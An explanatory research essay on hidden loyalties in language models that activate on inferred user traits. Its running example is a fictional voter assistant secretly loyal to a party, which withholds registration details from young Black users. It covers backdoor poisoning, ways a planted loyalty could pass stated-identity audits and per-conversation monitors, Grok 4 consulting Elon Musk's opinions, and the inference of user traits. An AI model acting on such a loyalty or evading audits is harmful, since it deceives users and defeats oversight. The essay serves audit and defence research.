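# Hidden loyalties keyed to inferred user attributes, and what audits that state the user's identity miss

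## What is a hidden loyalty keyed to an inferred attribute, and what does a stated-identity audit test?

A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a language model, to advance a particular party's interests. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of writing, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Their behaviour comes from that training, so nobody can find a loyalty by reading the code.

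Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a "secret loyalty" as a model's advancing the interests of a specific actor without its operators, auditors or users being told. They call that actor the principal, and their examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. A model whose published rules told it to favour its maker would have an overt loyalty. They think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties. Secret loyalties need technical work, because their makers design them to escape such scrutiny.

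A hidden loyalty could appear only with users whom the model takes to be of a certain age, race or class. An inferred attribute is a trait the model takes the user to have, rightly or wrongly. Users can reveal such traits without stating them, through their dialect, name or school. Many fairness and safety audits instead state the user's identity in the prompt ("I am a Black man"), change the statement and compare the answers. Such a test might never trigger behaviour that depends on the model inferring the identity.

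Suppose a civic group puts a voter-information assistant on its website, and someone with access to the model's training has made it loyal to party P, which does badly among young Black voters. Most people who ask how to register get a full answer. When the assistant infers from dialect and context that a user is a young Black voter, it gives the right deadline and form, and everything it says is true, but it doesn't mention that the county will reject the application without proof of address.

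The assistant and the plot are fictional, but some voters do expect to use chatbots for election information. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. This included 21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65, and 21% of voters of colour and 12% of white voters. The poll asked about candidates, so the figures may differ for questions about registration. Chatbots also commonly give true but incomplete answers. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website in only 39.4% of its answers. An auditor who checked party P's assistant only for false statements would pass it.

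### How widely it activates and how freely it acts

Kwon and colleagues sort hidden loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger the attacker chose in advance, such as a password, to checking every conversation for a chance to help the model's principal. Action breadth, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes it, ranges from a pre-specified action to actions the model chooses using its own judgement. A model that inserts one particular security flaw into software when it sees one particular word is narrow on both dimensions.

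The activation condition is whatever must be true of a conversation for the hidden behaviour to appear. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an invented model whose principal is Kim Jong Un. The model is helpful on 99% of queries but nudges the user towards North Korean framings when the conversation turns to the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. Its activation condition is a topic, so an auditor can test for it by working through topics. The condition for Party P's assistant combines a topic with a belief about the user. An auditor could ask it about registration many times in her own voice and never trigger the behaviour.

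An attacker could build party P's assistant in two ways. The simpler way is to plant a rule that the assistant omits the proof of address if the user seems young and Black. This is a backdoor, a planted trigger tied to a planted response, though the trigger is an impression of the user rather than the usual string of characters. The other way is to instil only the goal, which Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats as the defining feature of a loyalty. The attacker specifies whose interests count, and the model works out when to act, what would help and whether acting is worth the risk of detection. A model loyal to party P in this sense could derive the demographic rule from what it has learned about how people vote. A search of the training data would then not find the rule, because nobody wrote it down.

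The goal version requires much more of the model and the attacker. Kwon cites a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Kwon expects a loyalty that generalises to need substantially more, though how much more is an open question. An attacker with a limited aim like party P's seems more likely to choose the rule.

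### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known public case of undisclosed behaviour tied to one person is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in the blog post *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The visible reasoning showed that Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, included an instruction to look for sources from all sides but none to look up Musk's views. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's view when asked for its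 own.

Small changes in the question made a large difference to Grok's behaviour. When Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one", Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a comparison table. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but did not mention him when asked about the best type of mango. For a report that eNCA carried as *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, the news agency AFP asked Grok about the New York mayoral election. Grok found that Musk's latest posts did not mention the race, but noted that one candidate's minimum-wage plan could conflict with "Elon's vision". This detail most resembles a loyalty, because the model went beyond Musk's posts and estimated what he would want. The behaviour was inconsistent, however. AFP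 found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases, and Willison records another user's run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

xAI's explanation matched Willison's guess fairly closely. The company said that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. As The Decoder reported, xAI called this not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", changed the system prompt and announced a fix to the underlying model.

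Kwon and colleagues reasonably cite the episode as a warning, because a deployed product consulted one man's views and its makers had told nobody. It does not meet the definition of a hidden loyalty used here, because no one has shown that anybody put the behaviour there on purpose. The topic and wording of the question also triggered the behaviour, and nothing in the accounts by Willison, The Decoder or AFP ties it to who was asking. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats Grok as a possible accidental loyalty, which could arise if advancing the chief executive's interests happened to be a good proxy for whatever the training rewarded. The essay adds that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, a deliberate one becomes easier to explain away as accidental.

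A political lean is even weaker evidence of a hidden loyalty. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (October 2026) described a study by Convovo in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of races and OpenAI's GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), the study covered nearly 500 races, and Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no access to the web. Much of the lean therefore seems to come from what Grok finds when it searches. The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some of the Grok requests. xAI should explain these instructions, but their presence alone doesn't identify a principal.

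### Unintended bias, disclosed personalisation and loyalty

From the outside, party P's assistant looks like a chatbot that gives some people less complete answers than others. Chatbots already do this without a hidden loyalty, in a pattern that would suit party P. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voters' questions about ten US states to six models from six developers, in English and in Spanish. The answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. About 64% of that drop came from answers that had the core facts right but hedged or left something out, such as a deadline, the option of a provisional ballot, or part of the list of accepted documents.

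Yet the pattern is poor evidence of a loyalty, because all six models did worse in Spanish, with drops ranging from seven points for GPT-5.5 to more than twenty for Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that loyalties should not correlate across companies, since a single principal is unlikely to penetrate all of them. A gap found in every model more likely has a shared, ordinary cause. De la Fuente and colleagues saw one such cause, literal translation that confused distinct electoral terms. Any auditor can easily make this comparison with other developers' models. It is less useful for showing that a loyalty exists, since one model can have an unusually large gap simply because it is a worse model.

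Other products openly treat users differently based on what they infer about them. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users placed in the teenage version get an email and a prompt to verify their age, and adults who verify get the ordinary version back. This behaviour is keyed to an inferred attribute, but it isn't a hidden loyalty, because OpenAI has published the practice and its purpose and users can contest the result.

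A hidden loyalty is deliberate, unlike unintended bias, and secret, unlike disclosed personalisation. Neither difference is visible in the assistant's answers. A behavioural audit can establish that this assistant gives young Black users worse registration advice than it gives others, which is reason enough to fix it. Showing that it does so in order to benefit party P requires other kinds of evidence, such as training data, access logs, or a pattern that follows the party's interests from state to state.

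### What the existing defences look for

Kwon and colleagues review four layers of defence and find gaps in all of them. Developers can screen training data, but some traits pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless. Evaluators can list likely principals, test the model in situations where those principals' interests are at stake, and run matched controls, but models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers can look inside the model for signs that one entity has a special status in guiding its actions, but a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from plain knowledge about that entity. Operators can monitor the model in use, which should confine a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes acts if the monitoring is good and nobody has tampered with the monitor. One team planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with only 32 poisoned examples.

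Two of these look different once the loyalty depends on the user. First, party P wants only subtle, low-stakes acts. Leaving out one line about proof of address is trivial, but repeating the omission across thousands of conversations does damage, so a monitor that judges conversations one at a time offers little reassurance. Second, a matched control for a principal swaps party P for party Q and keeps the user the same, but the comparison that would expose this assistant swaps the user.

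Keying a loyalty to an inferred attribute also enlarges the search. It helps defenders that there are only so many actors for whom anyone would plausibly corrupt a model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number at about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training counts. With 25 principals, 20 kinds of user and five ways of hinting at each kind (the last two figures are only illustrative), an auditor has 2,500 combinations to try before varying the topic. The search is still finite, and software can do most of it.

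How much an auditor can test depends on access. A black-box auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box auditor can also examine its internals. To find out whether either kind of audit works, researchers try it on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Lamerton and Roger did this for narrow loyalties in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

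### From trait to behaviour

A user's actual trait can affect a model's behaviour through a chain of steps. The trait can show up in the prompt as a stated attribute or as cues, the model infers an attribute from these, and the inferred attribute influences its behaviour. A stated attribute is a trait that the prompt declares. A cue is anything that suggests a trait without declaring it. Dialect is a cue that can also serve as a proxy, meaning a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a trait because the two are correlated (discrimination law has its own uses of the word).

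| Link | In the running example | In a stated-identity audit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trait | A Black student aged 19 | The auditor plays the user |
| Stated attribute | None: she mentions neither age nor race | Changes from version to version |
| Cues | Her dialect and the college she names | Stay the same in every version |
| Inferred attribute | The assistant takes her to be young and Black | Presumed to follow the statement |
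| Behaviour | The answer omits the proof of address | The auditor compares it across versions |

The model infers an attribute *I* = *g*(*S*, *C*) from the stated attribute *S* and the cues *C*. Its answer is *B* = *f*(*S*, *C*, *I*), because the wording of a question can affect the answer directly as well as through what the model infers. A stated-identity audit keeps *C* fixed, changes *S*, and checks whether *B* changes. The student's prompt has no *S* and a different *C*, so the audit doesn't test her case.

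The audit's result applies to her only if the stated identity leads the model to the same inference as her dialect and college would, and if the answer depends only on that inference, not on how the model reached it. The first condition can fail in ordinary ways. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, uses stated age as one signal among several, so a user may state one age and get the treatment meant for another.

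An attacker can deliberately make the second fail. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a test in which the auditor types "I am X" followed by a harmful request, for each possible principal X, and looks for a jump in compliance. The essay rejects that wording because a sophisticated attacker would have trained the model to behave well on such prompts, and it recommends realistic prompts instead. The identity stated in that test is the principal's, but the same reasoning applies to the people a loyalty harms. Whoever built party P's assistant would train it to give a complete answer to anyone who states their race. The assistant would then pass a stated-identity audit, and party P would lose very little, since few people asking how to register begin by stating their race.

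A cue-based audit changes only the cues to the user's identity, without stating it, and compares the answers. It is harder to run well. States United's study included something like one, comparing a Google account that had a history of election-sceptic browsing with a private session. All 79 responses to that account were bare lists of links. But Google had begun replacing its written summaries with such lists around 2 February 2026, the day data collection from the account began, so the comparison can't show whether the browsing history made any difference. Even without that overlap, a finding of no difference is ambiguous unless the auditor also knows the inference rate, the share of conversations in which the model takes the user to have the trait. If the assistant never took the test user to be young and Black, the audit has not tested whether that inference changes its answers.

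## What can a model work out about a user who has said nothing about themselves?

Party P's assistant can treat young Black voters worse only if it can identify them. How well a language model can do this depends mostly on how much text it has. Given months of someone's chats, a model usually infers their country and sex correctly. In the most realistic test on single conversations, a strong model did barely better than guessing the most common group every time.

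### Long records

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess eight personal traits. In one of their illustrations, someone complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the traits. Its error rates ranged from 2.2% for sex to 37.5% for income.

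These figures overstate how much a model can infer about an ordinary user. Staab and colleagues didn't know who the Redditors were, so they labelled the traits by reading the comments, and scored the models only where they felt fairly certain of the label. This excluded anyone who gave nothing away. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and about a quarter of their labels were in the easiest class, where the comments often contain the trait directly and the model has little to infer. But even after a commercial anonymiser had removed places, ages and similar details, GPT-4 could still locate about 55% of the users, down from 86%.

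A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this by giving GPT-4 hidden instructions to find out a user's age, sex and place of residence while making pleasant conversation. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. An assistant that needed one more cue about a user could ask which college they attend, "so I can find your polling place", and few people would think it odd.

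Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, checked a model's guesses about users against the users' own survey answers. They analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages that a filter flagged as stating a trait, they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for each user's age bracket, gender and country. Llama's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's "woman" guesses that were right) with recall (the share of the women it found). When Llama settled on the right answer, it had typically needed only the first 5% of the history for country or gender, the smallest portion tested, and the first 70% for age.

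Llama's errors mostly leaned towards young, male and Western users. It took 165 of the 360 women for men. It misplaced about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, often putting them in the United States or Britain, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its explanations show that it took technical questions as signs of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. Brazilians were easier to place because they wrote in Portuguese. A hidden loyalty would act on these errors too, so a woman of 50 who asks about 3D modelling software might get the treatment meant for young men.

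Party P cares about how people vote, and race and age are only proxies for that. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether users of Debate.org and Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. GPT-4o could infer little from a single text, scoring 0.65 on one Debate.org argument and 0.62 on one user's comments in one Reddit forum, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Combining its most confident guesses across a user's non-political texts raised these scores to 0.69 and 0.80, respectively. Texts about religion, science and health revealed more than those about sport, music or fashion. The Reddit users were all popular commenters in a partisan forum, so ordinary voters' politics are probably harder to infer.

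GPT-4o's most confident guesses scored above 0.8 even from a single text, while its least confident guesses were no better than chance. This helps an attacker, because a disloyal model doesn't need to act on every target and could act only on users whose attributes it infers with high confidence.

### One conversation

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight Chinese model, could infer seven traits of a user from a single conversation. The conversations came from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 real English conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. It guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

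The table compares these results with those from longer records. Figures in brackets are the scores for always guessing the most common group. The studies grouped and scored traits differently, so only large differences between columns are meaningful.

| Trait | Reddit comments, GPT-4, share correct (Staab and colleagues) | ChatGPT history, Llama 3.3 70B, F1 (Zaman and Garimella) | One conversation, Kimi K2.6, F1 (Neplenbroek and colleagues) |
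|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 97.8% | 0.76 (0.52) | 0.59 (0.50) |
| Age | 78.3% | 0.51 (0.23) | 0.51 (0.53) |
| Place or country | 86.2% | 0.86 (0.26) | – |
| Education | 67.8% | 0.78, 212 Indian users only | 0.33 (0.60) |
| Income | 62.5% | 0.56, 212 Indian users only | – |
| Relationship | 91.5% | – | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Religion | – | 0.71, 212 Indian users only | 0.59 (0.60) |
| Vote | – | 0.52, 212 Indian users only | – |
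| Ethnicity | – | – | 0.68 (0.73) |

Kimi's results suggest that party P's assistant would be hard to build, because it would have to infer the student's age and ethnicity. But the results may understate what a model can do, because the researchers asked for all seven traits in one prompt and turned off extended reasoning to save money.

Specific cues to race aren't clearly more informative than whole conversations. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled the same groups to models in several ways, including first names such as Tyrone, African American Vernacular English, and earlier conversations by Black users. They conclude that cues differ in how strongly they signal a group. When they asked the small model Llama 3.1 8B for the user's race, it mostly answered "White" unless the prompt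 stated the race, as Neplenbroek and colleagues report. If a planted rule depended on the same judgement, it would seldom fire on the student's dialect. An auditor who tested that model with dialect would also find a very low inference rate.

### Recognising the writer

Sometimes a model recognises the person from their writing and doesn't need to infer their traits. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, never-public reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Redditors. This works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the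 writer of none of the 91 stories by people it did not know.

A 19-year-old who has published nothing is therefore fairly safe from recognition, but an auditor with a long publication record may not be. Models can also recognise one another's writing. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A one-line question about registration gives a model far less evidence than the stories and articles in that test. But an auditor who has a chatbot write long test conversations should assume that a capable model could distinguish them from conversations with a real voter.

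More reasoning also helped Fable 5.2 name authors. Among Redditors it rated only a little familiar, it named 8% correctly at low effort and 38% at maximum effort. Naming an author is a different task from guessing an age, but this result is a reason not to treat Kimi's scores as an upper limit.

With web search, a model can also recognize less prominent people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agent correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were easier than most to find because all of them had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. An assistant with web access and a long memory of the user might be able to do the same, but a registration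 assistant given only one question couldn't.

### Reading the inference inside the model

What a model answers when someone asks for a user's race can differ from what it has picked up. To get at the latter, researchers use linear probes. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, the activation vector *h*. A linear probe is a small classifier that works from this list alone:

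*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The list *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into a probability *p*. To build a probe for "this user is a woman", a researcher records *h* for many conversations with users whose gender she knows. She adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the women and low for the men, then tests the probe on conversations she held back.

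High accuracy on those conversations proves that the model's activations differ between the two groups in a way that a weighted sum can detect. It doesn't prove that the model uses the difference when it answers, or that the difference concerns gender. If most of the women in the data asked about skincare, a probe that detected skincare would score just as well. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model could hold it in a form that a weighted sum misses.

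In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to find what they call a "user model" in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chatbot from Meta. They appended "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation, replacing "gender" when testing another trait, and read the activations at the last word. Their best probes correctly identified gender in 94% of conversations, education in 96%, socioeconomic status in 97% and age in 98%.

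They also tested whether the chatbot used this information. They took a probe's weights as a direction, pushed the activations along it in ten of the model's layers, and compared the answers to 30 questions per trait. For the probes that worked best, GPT-4 correctly identified the imposed trait in 93% to 100% of the answers. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights. Party P would want a similar effect, where the user gets a worse answer to the same question and nothing alerts them to it.

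Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures are weaker evidence about real users, because GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the conversations under instructions to reflect the user's trait. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the trait is then present mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote the text. When Neplenbroek and colleagues later trained probes on real conversations, using small Gemma and Llama models, the best probes scored only about 0.4 across all groups and about 0.7 when choosing between two groups of equal size. The probes beat guessing in the later layers, so the models encode some information about the user, but far less than Chen and colleagues' figures suggest.

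### Interests that contradict a stated identity

In a 2025 experiment, Neplenbroek and colleagues separated what users state about themselves from what stereotypes suggest. A simulated user opens with either a plain greeting or a stated attribute, such as being 16. Over six rounds, the user then asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers built 14,000 such conversations, covering 13 groups by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, and ran them on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained their probes only on the opening messages and included a "no information" class, so the probes could not learn the stereotypes in training.

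Even when users did not state their identity, the interests they mentioned changed what the models inferred about them. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian interests, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Asking the models directly would not have revealed this, because they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked questions such as "What is my race?" But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

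A stated attribute reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. Some users stated one identity and then mentioned interests typical of another. When these users said they were white or non-binary, or had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of cases and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. The probe on Llama matched the stated identity more often, but still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. An auditor who states a user's identity in the prompt therefore can't assume that the model will represent the user that way.

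The exact percentages call for some caution because the probes were trained on one-line greetings and may misread longer conversations. On Llama and Gemma, their predictions drifted towards "child" even when nobody had mentioned age and all the items were neutral. The tests also used six rounds of nothing but stereotypes, which is much stronger evidence than most users give. The models' own answers are more reliable than the probes, and they showed a smaller effect. When the user's stated gender and interests clashed, the share of Gemma's answers to indirect questions that mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those interests rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

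Pushing the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected the models' representation of the user. For users who had stated nothing, the researchers pushed towards "no information" instead, and the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It seems easier to replace a model's representation of the user than to remove it.

### Matched dialogues with and without cues

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Yan, Wu and Le looked for the link between the internal signal and the answer. They used GPT-4o to write 50 matched sets of dialogues. The dialogues in a set share a scenario, but each of the five user turns contains either a cue to one group, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, or neutral filler. Every dialogue ends with a request for five films. They tested nine groups on five models of 7 to 14 billion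 parameters. They measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral dialogue, and how many of the films GPT-4o associated with the cued group.

Cues that the user was Black and cues that the user was a child shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues that the user was White shifted them in none. The models may already treat an unknown user as White, which would fit Llama's tendency to answer "White" in Tonneau and colleagues' test. The result would be the same if the cues for a White user were weak.

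To measure the internal signal, Yan and colleagues compared activations at the end of the final request in the layers where the cue had its effect:

*s* = ‖*h*(cued) − *h*(neutral)‖ / ‖*h*(request alone)‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, so *s* is the size of the change that the cues make, relative to the activations for the bare request. In the dialogues with cues to a Black user, a larger *s* went with a larger change in the films, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models on the plot measure. The strongest correlation in the study was 0.87, for cues to an Asian user in Llama 3 8B. The correlation for cues to a White user never exceeded 0.34.

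The student in the running example is both young and Black, and a rule that required both traits would need the model to track both kinds of cue at once. When dialogues mixed cues to two traits, the models did track both. A weighted sum of the two separate signals reproduced the combined signal fairly well, with an average fit of 0.65 out of 1, against 0.44 for one signal alone. But the shift in the models' recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

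The researchers then removed one trait's signal while the model wrote its answer. With *v* as the average direction of that signal, scaled to length 1, they replaced *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − α(*v*·*h*)*v*

Setting α to 1 deletes the signal, and larger values reverse it. At α = 5 on Qwen3-8B, the share of race-associated films fell by 12.8 percentage points in dialogues that mixed race and age cues, and by 9.2 points in those that mixed race and gender cues. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics was usually less effective, and on Mistral 7B it sometimes made the problem worse. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 2.8 points at most. But the method was fairly imprecise. It significantly reduced the targeted content in only 7 of 18 settings, and the other trait's content stayed the same in only 3 of those.

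This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because removing the signal changed the answer. But Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first infer a user's race and then act on it. A dialogue about Kwanzaa differs from its neutral version in topic as well as in what it suggests about the user, and a model might recommend films about Black families simply to stay on topic. This distinction matters for explaining the behaviour, but Party P wouldn't need the model to infer race. A rule that responded to topics Black voters raise more often than other voters do would still mostly affect Black voters.

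### Voices

Users who speak to an assistant can reveal their gender and age through their voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models that take speech as input. When offered the possible answers, the models correctly identified the gender of 95.2% of female speakers and 83.2% of male speakers on average. Age was harder to identify, and results varied widely between models. MOSS-Audio recognised 96.3% of elderly speakers as elderly, while Audio Flamingo 3 recognised none.

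The speaker's voice had little effect on how often the models stereotyped. Ambilduke and colleagues had the same models choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of what a speaker said, given either a recording or a bare transcript. Compared with the transcript, the recording raised stereotypical choices by 2.1 percentage points for women and 4 for elderly speakers. Adding a written label to the recording raised them by a further 4.7 points for women and 20.1 for elderly speakers. Qwen3-Omni correctly recognised 88.1% of elderly speakers, yet it chose the stereotype 53.1% of the time from the voice alone and 85.3% of the time when the prompt gave the speaker's age.

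The models did no better when the researchers asked them to use the speaker's voice. When choosing between otherwise identical men's and women's products, they picked the right one for male speakers 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. All of them did well when the speaker's gender was written in the prompt, so the difficulty lies mainly in connecting the voice to the answer. An attacker could try to train a model to make that connection, which the researchers did not try.

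For these speech models, an audit that states the user's identity would find more stereotyping than one that relies on voices, which is the opposite of what party P's builder would want. However, the voices were synthetic, and Ambilduke and colleagues tested for stereotyping only by age and gender. They did not test accent, so the study doesn't show how the models would treat the student if they heard her speak.

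## Do a model's answers change with whom it takes the user to be?

Models' answers do change with signs of who the user is, but usually only slightly, and often for reasons that may be unrelated to who the model thinks the user is. Yan and colleagues found that mentioning Kwanzaa changed which films models recommended, but film recommendations should depend on the user's interests. A stricter test uses questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache.

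### Real conversations before fixed questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, ran this test using the real conversations in PRISM, whose 1,396 participants had given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers added one new question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it, and tested every combination of conversation and question on two open models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

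The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. A doctor confirmed that the medical advice should not depend on who was asking, and the benefits and salary questions included all the relevant facts about the user. Each question was worded the same way for every user, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

Most questions required a yes or a no. For these, Kearney and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each word and calculated

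*y* = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

For each question, they then used a regression to estimate how *y* differed between groups, such as Black and White users. The regression accounted for age, gender and conversation type, and for most people having contributed several conversations. If a difference was significant at *p* < 0.05, they called the model "sensitive" to that trait on that question. A second regression pooled all the questions in a domain to test whether the answers shifted in a consistent direction.

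Both models' answers to many questions changed with the user's race or gender. In some domains, more than half of the answers differed between Black and White users or between women and men. Llama's answers differed for Black users on slightly under half of the medical questions. For non-binary users, around 10% to 20% of answers differed in every domain.

The table lists the consistent shifts that Kearney and colleagues describe, with a dash where they describe none. The comparison groups are men, White users and young users.

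| Domain | Gender | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (102 questions) | Qwen recommended care less often to non-binary users | Both tended to recommend care more often to non-White users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity | Less care recommended to older users |
| Law (100) | Llama gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers | Qwen gave Black users more favourable answers and users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones | – |
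| Benefits (100) | Both were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified | – | – |
| Politics (132) | Both gave women and non-binary users more liberal answers | Both gave Hispanic users more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones | More conservative answers for older users |
| Salaries (100) | Llama suggested more for women, Qwen more for non-binary users | Both suggested less for non-White users | Less suggested for older users |

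The shifts were small. The largest average salary difference was just over $400, or 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the plotted shifts by gender and ethnicity are mostly below 0.1 in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 52.5%. So a model that "changes its answer" on half the questions has mostly become slightly more or less likely to say "yes", and few users would get a different answer as a result.

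The two models also tended to shift in the same direction for the same groups in medicine (correlation 0.68) and politics (0.81). As with the Spanish election answers, a pattern shared by two companies' models suggests an ordinary cause. In law, the correlation was −0.52, so groups that one model favoured tended to do worse with the other.

### Chance, topic and nationality

At a threshold of 0.05, about five questions in a hundred would appear sensitive even if the user's identity made no difference. Kearney and colleagues describe no correction for this. Chance can't explain the 50% figure, but it could explain part of the 10% to 20% for non-binary users. There were very few non-binary users, and the same conversations came before every question, so a few unusual conversations could have affected many questions at once.

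The choice of questions also raises the figures. For medicine and law, the researchers picked the versions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to change. This makes sense for finding an effect, but it overstates how often an ordinary question would be sensitive. The researchers also counted a question as unaffected if the model gave nearly the same answer every time and the regression failed, which lowers the figures.

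A more serious problem is that the conversations differ in content as well as style. PRISM's organisers asked some participants to talk about their values or about something controversial. If older users argued for conservative positions more often, a model could give them more conservative answers afterwards without inferring their age. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the broad type of conversation, but not for its topic or the opinions in it. They also kept conversations in which users may have stated their identity, so stated attributes could explain some of the effect. Tonneau and colleagues cite follow-up work by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which the topic of the earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice.

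The comparison by race is also confounded by geography, because the vast majority of PRISM's Black participants come from Africa. Comparing Black and White users therefore largely means comparing Africans with people from elsewhere, which is weak evidence of how a model would treat a Black student in the United States.

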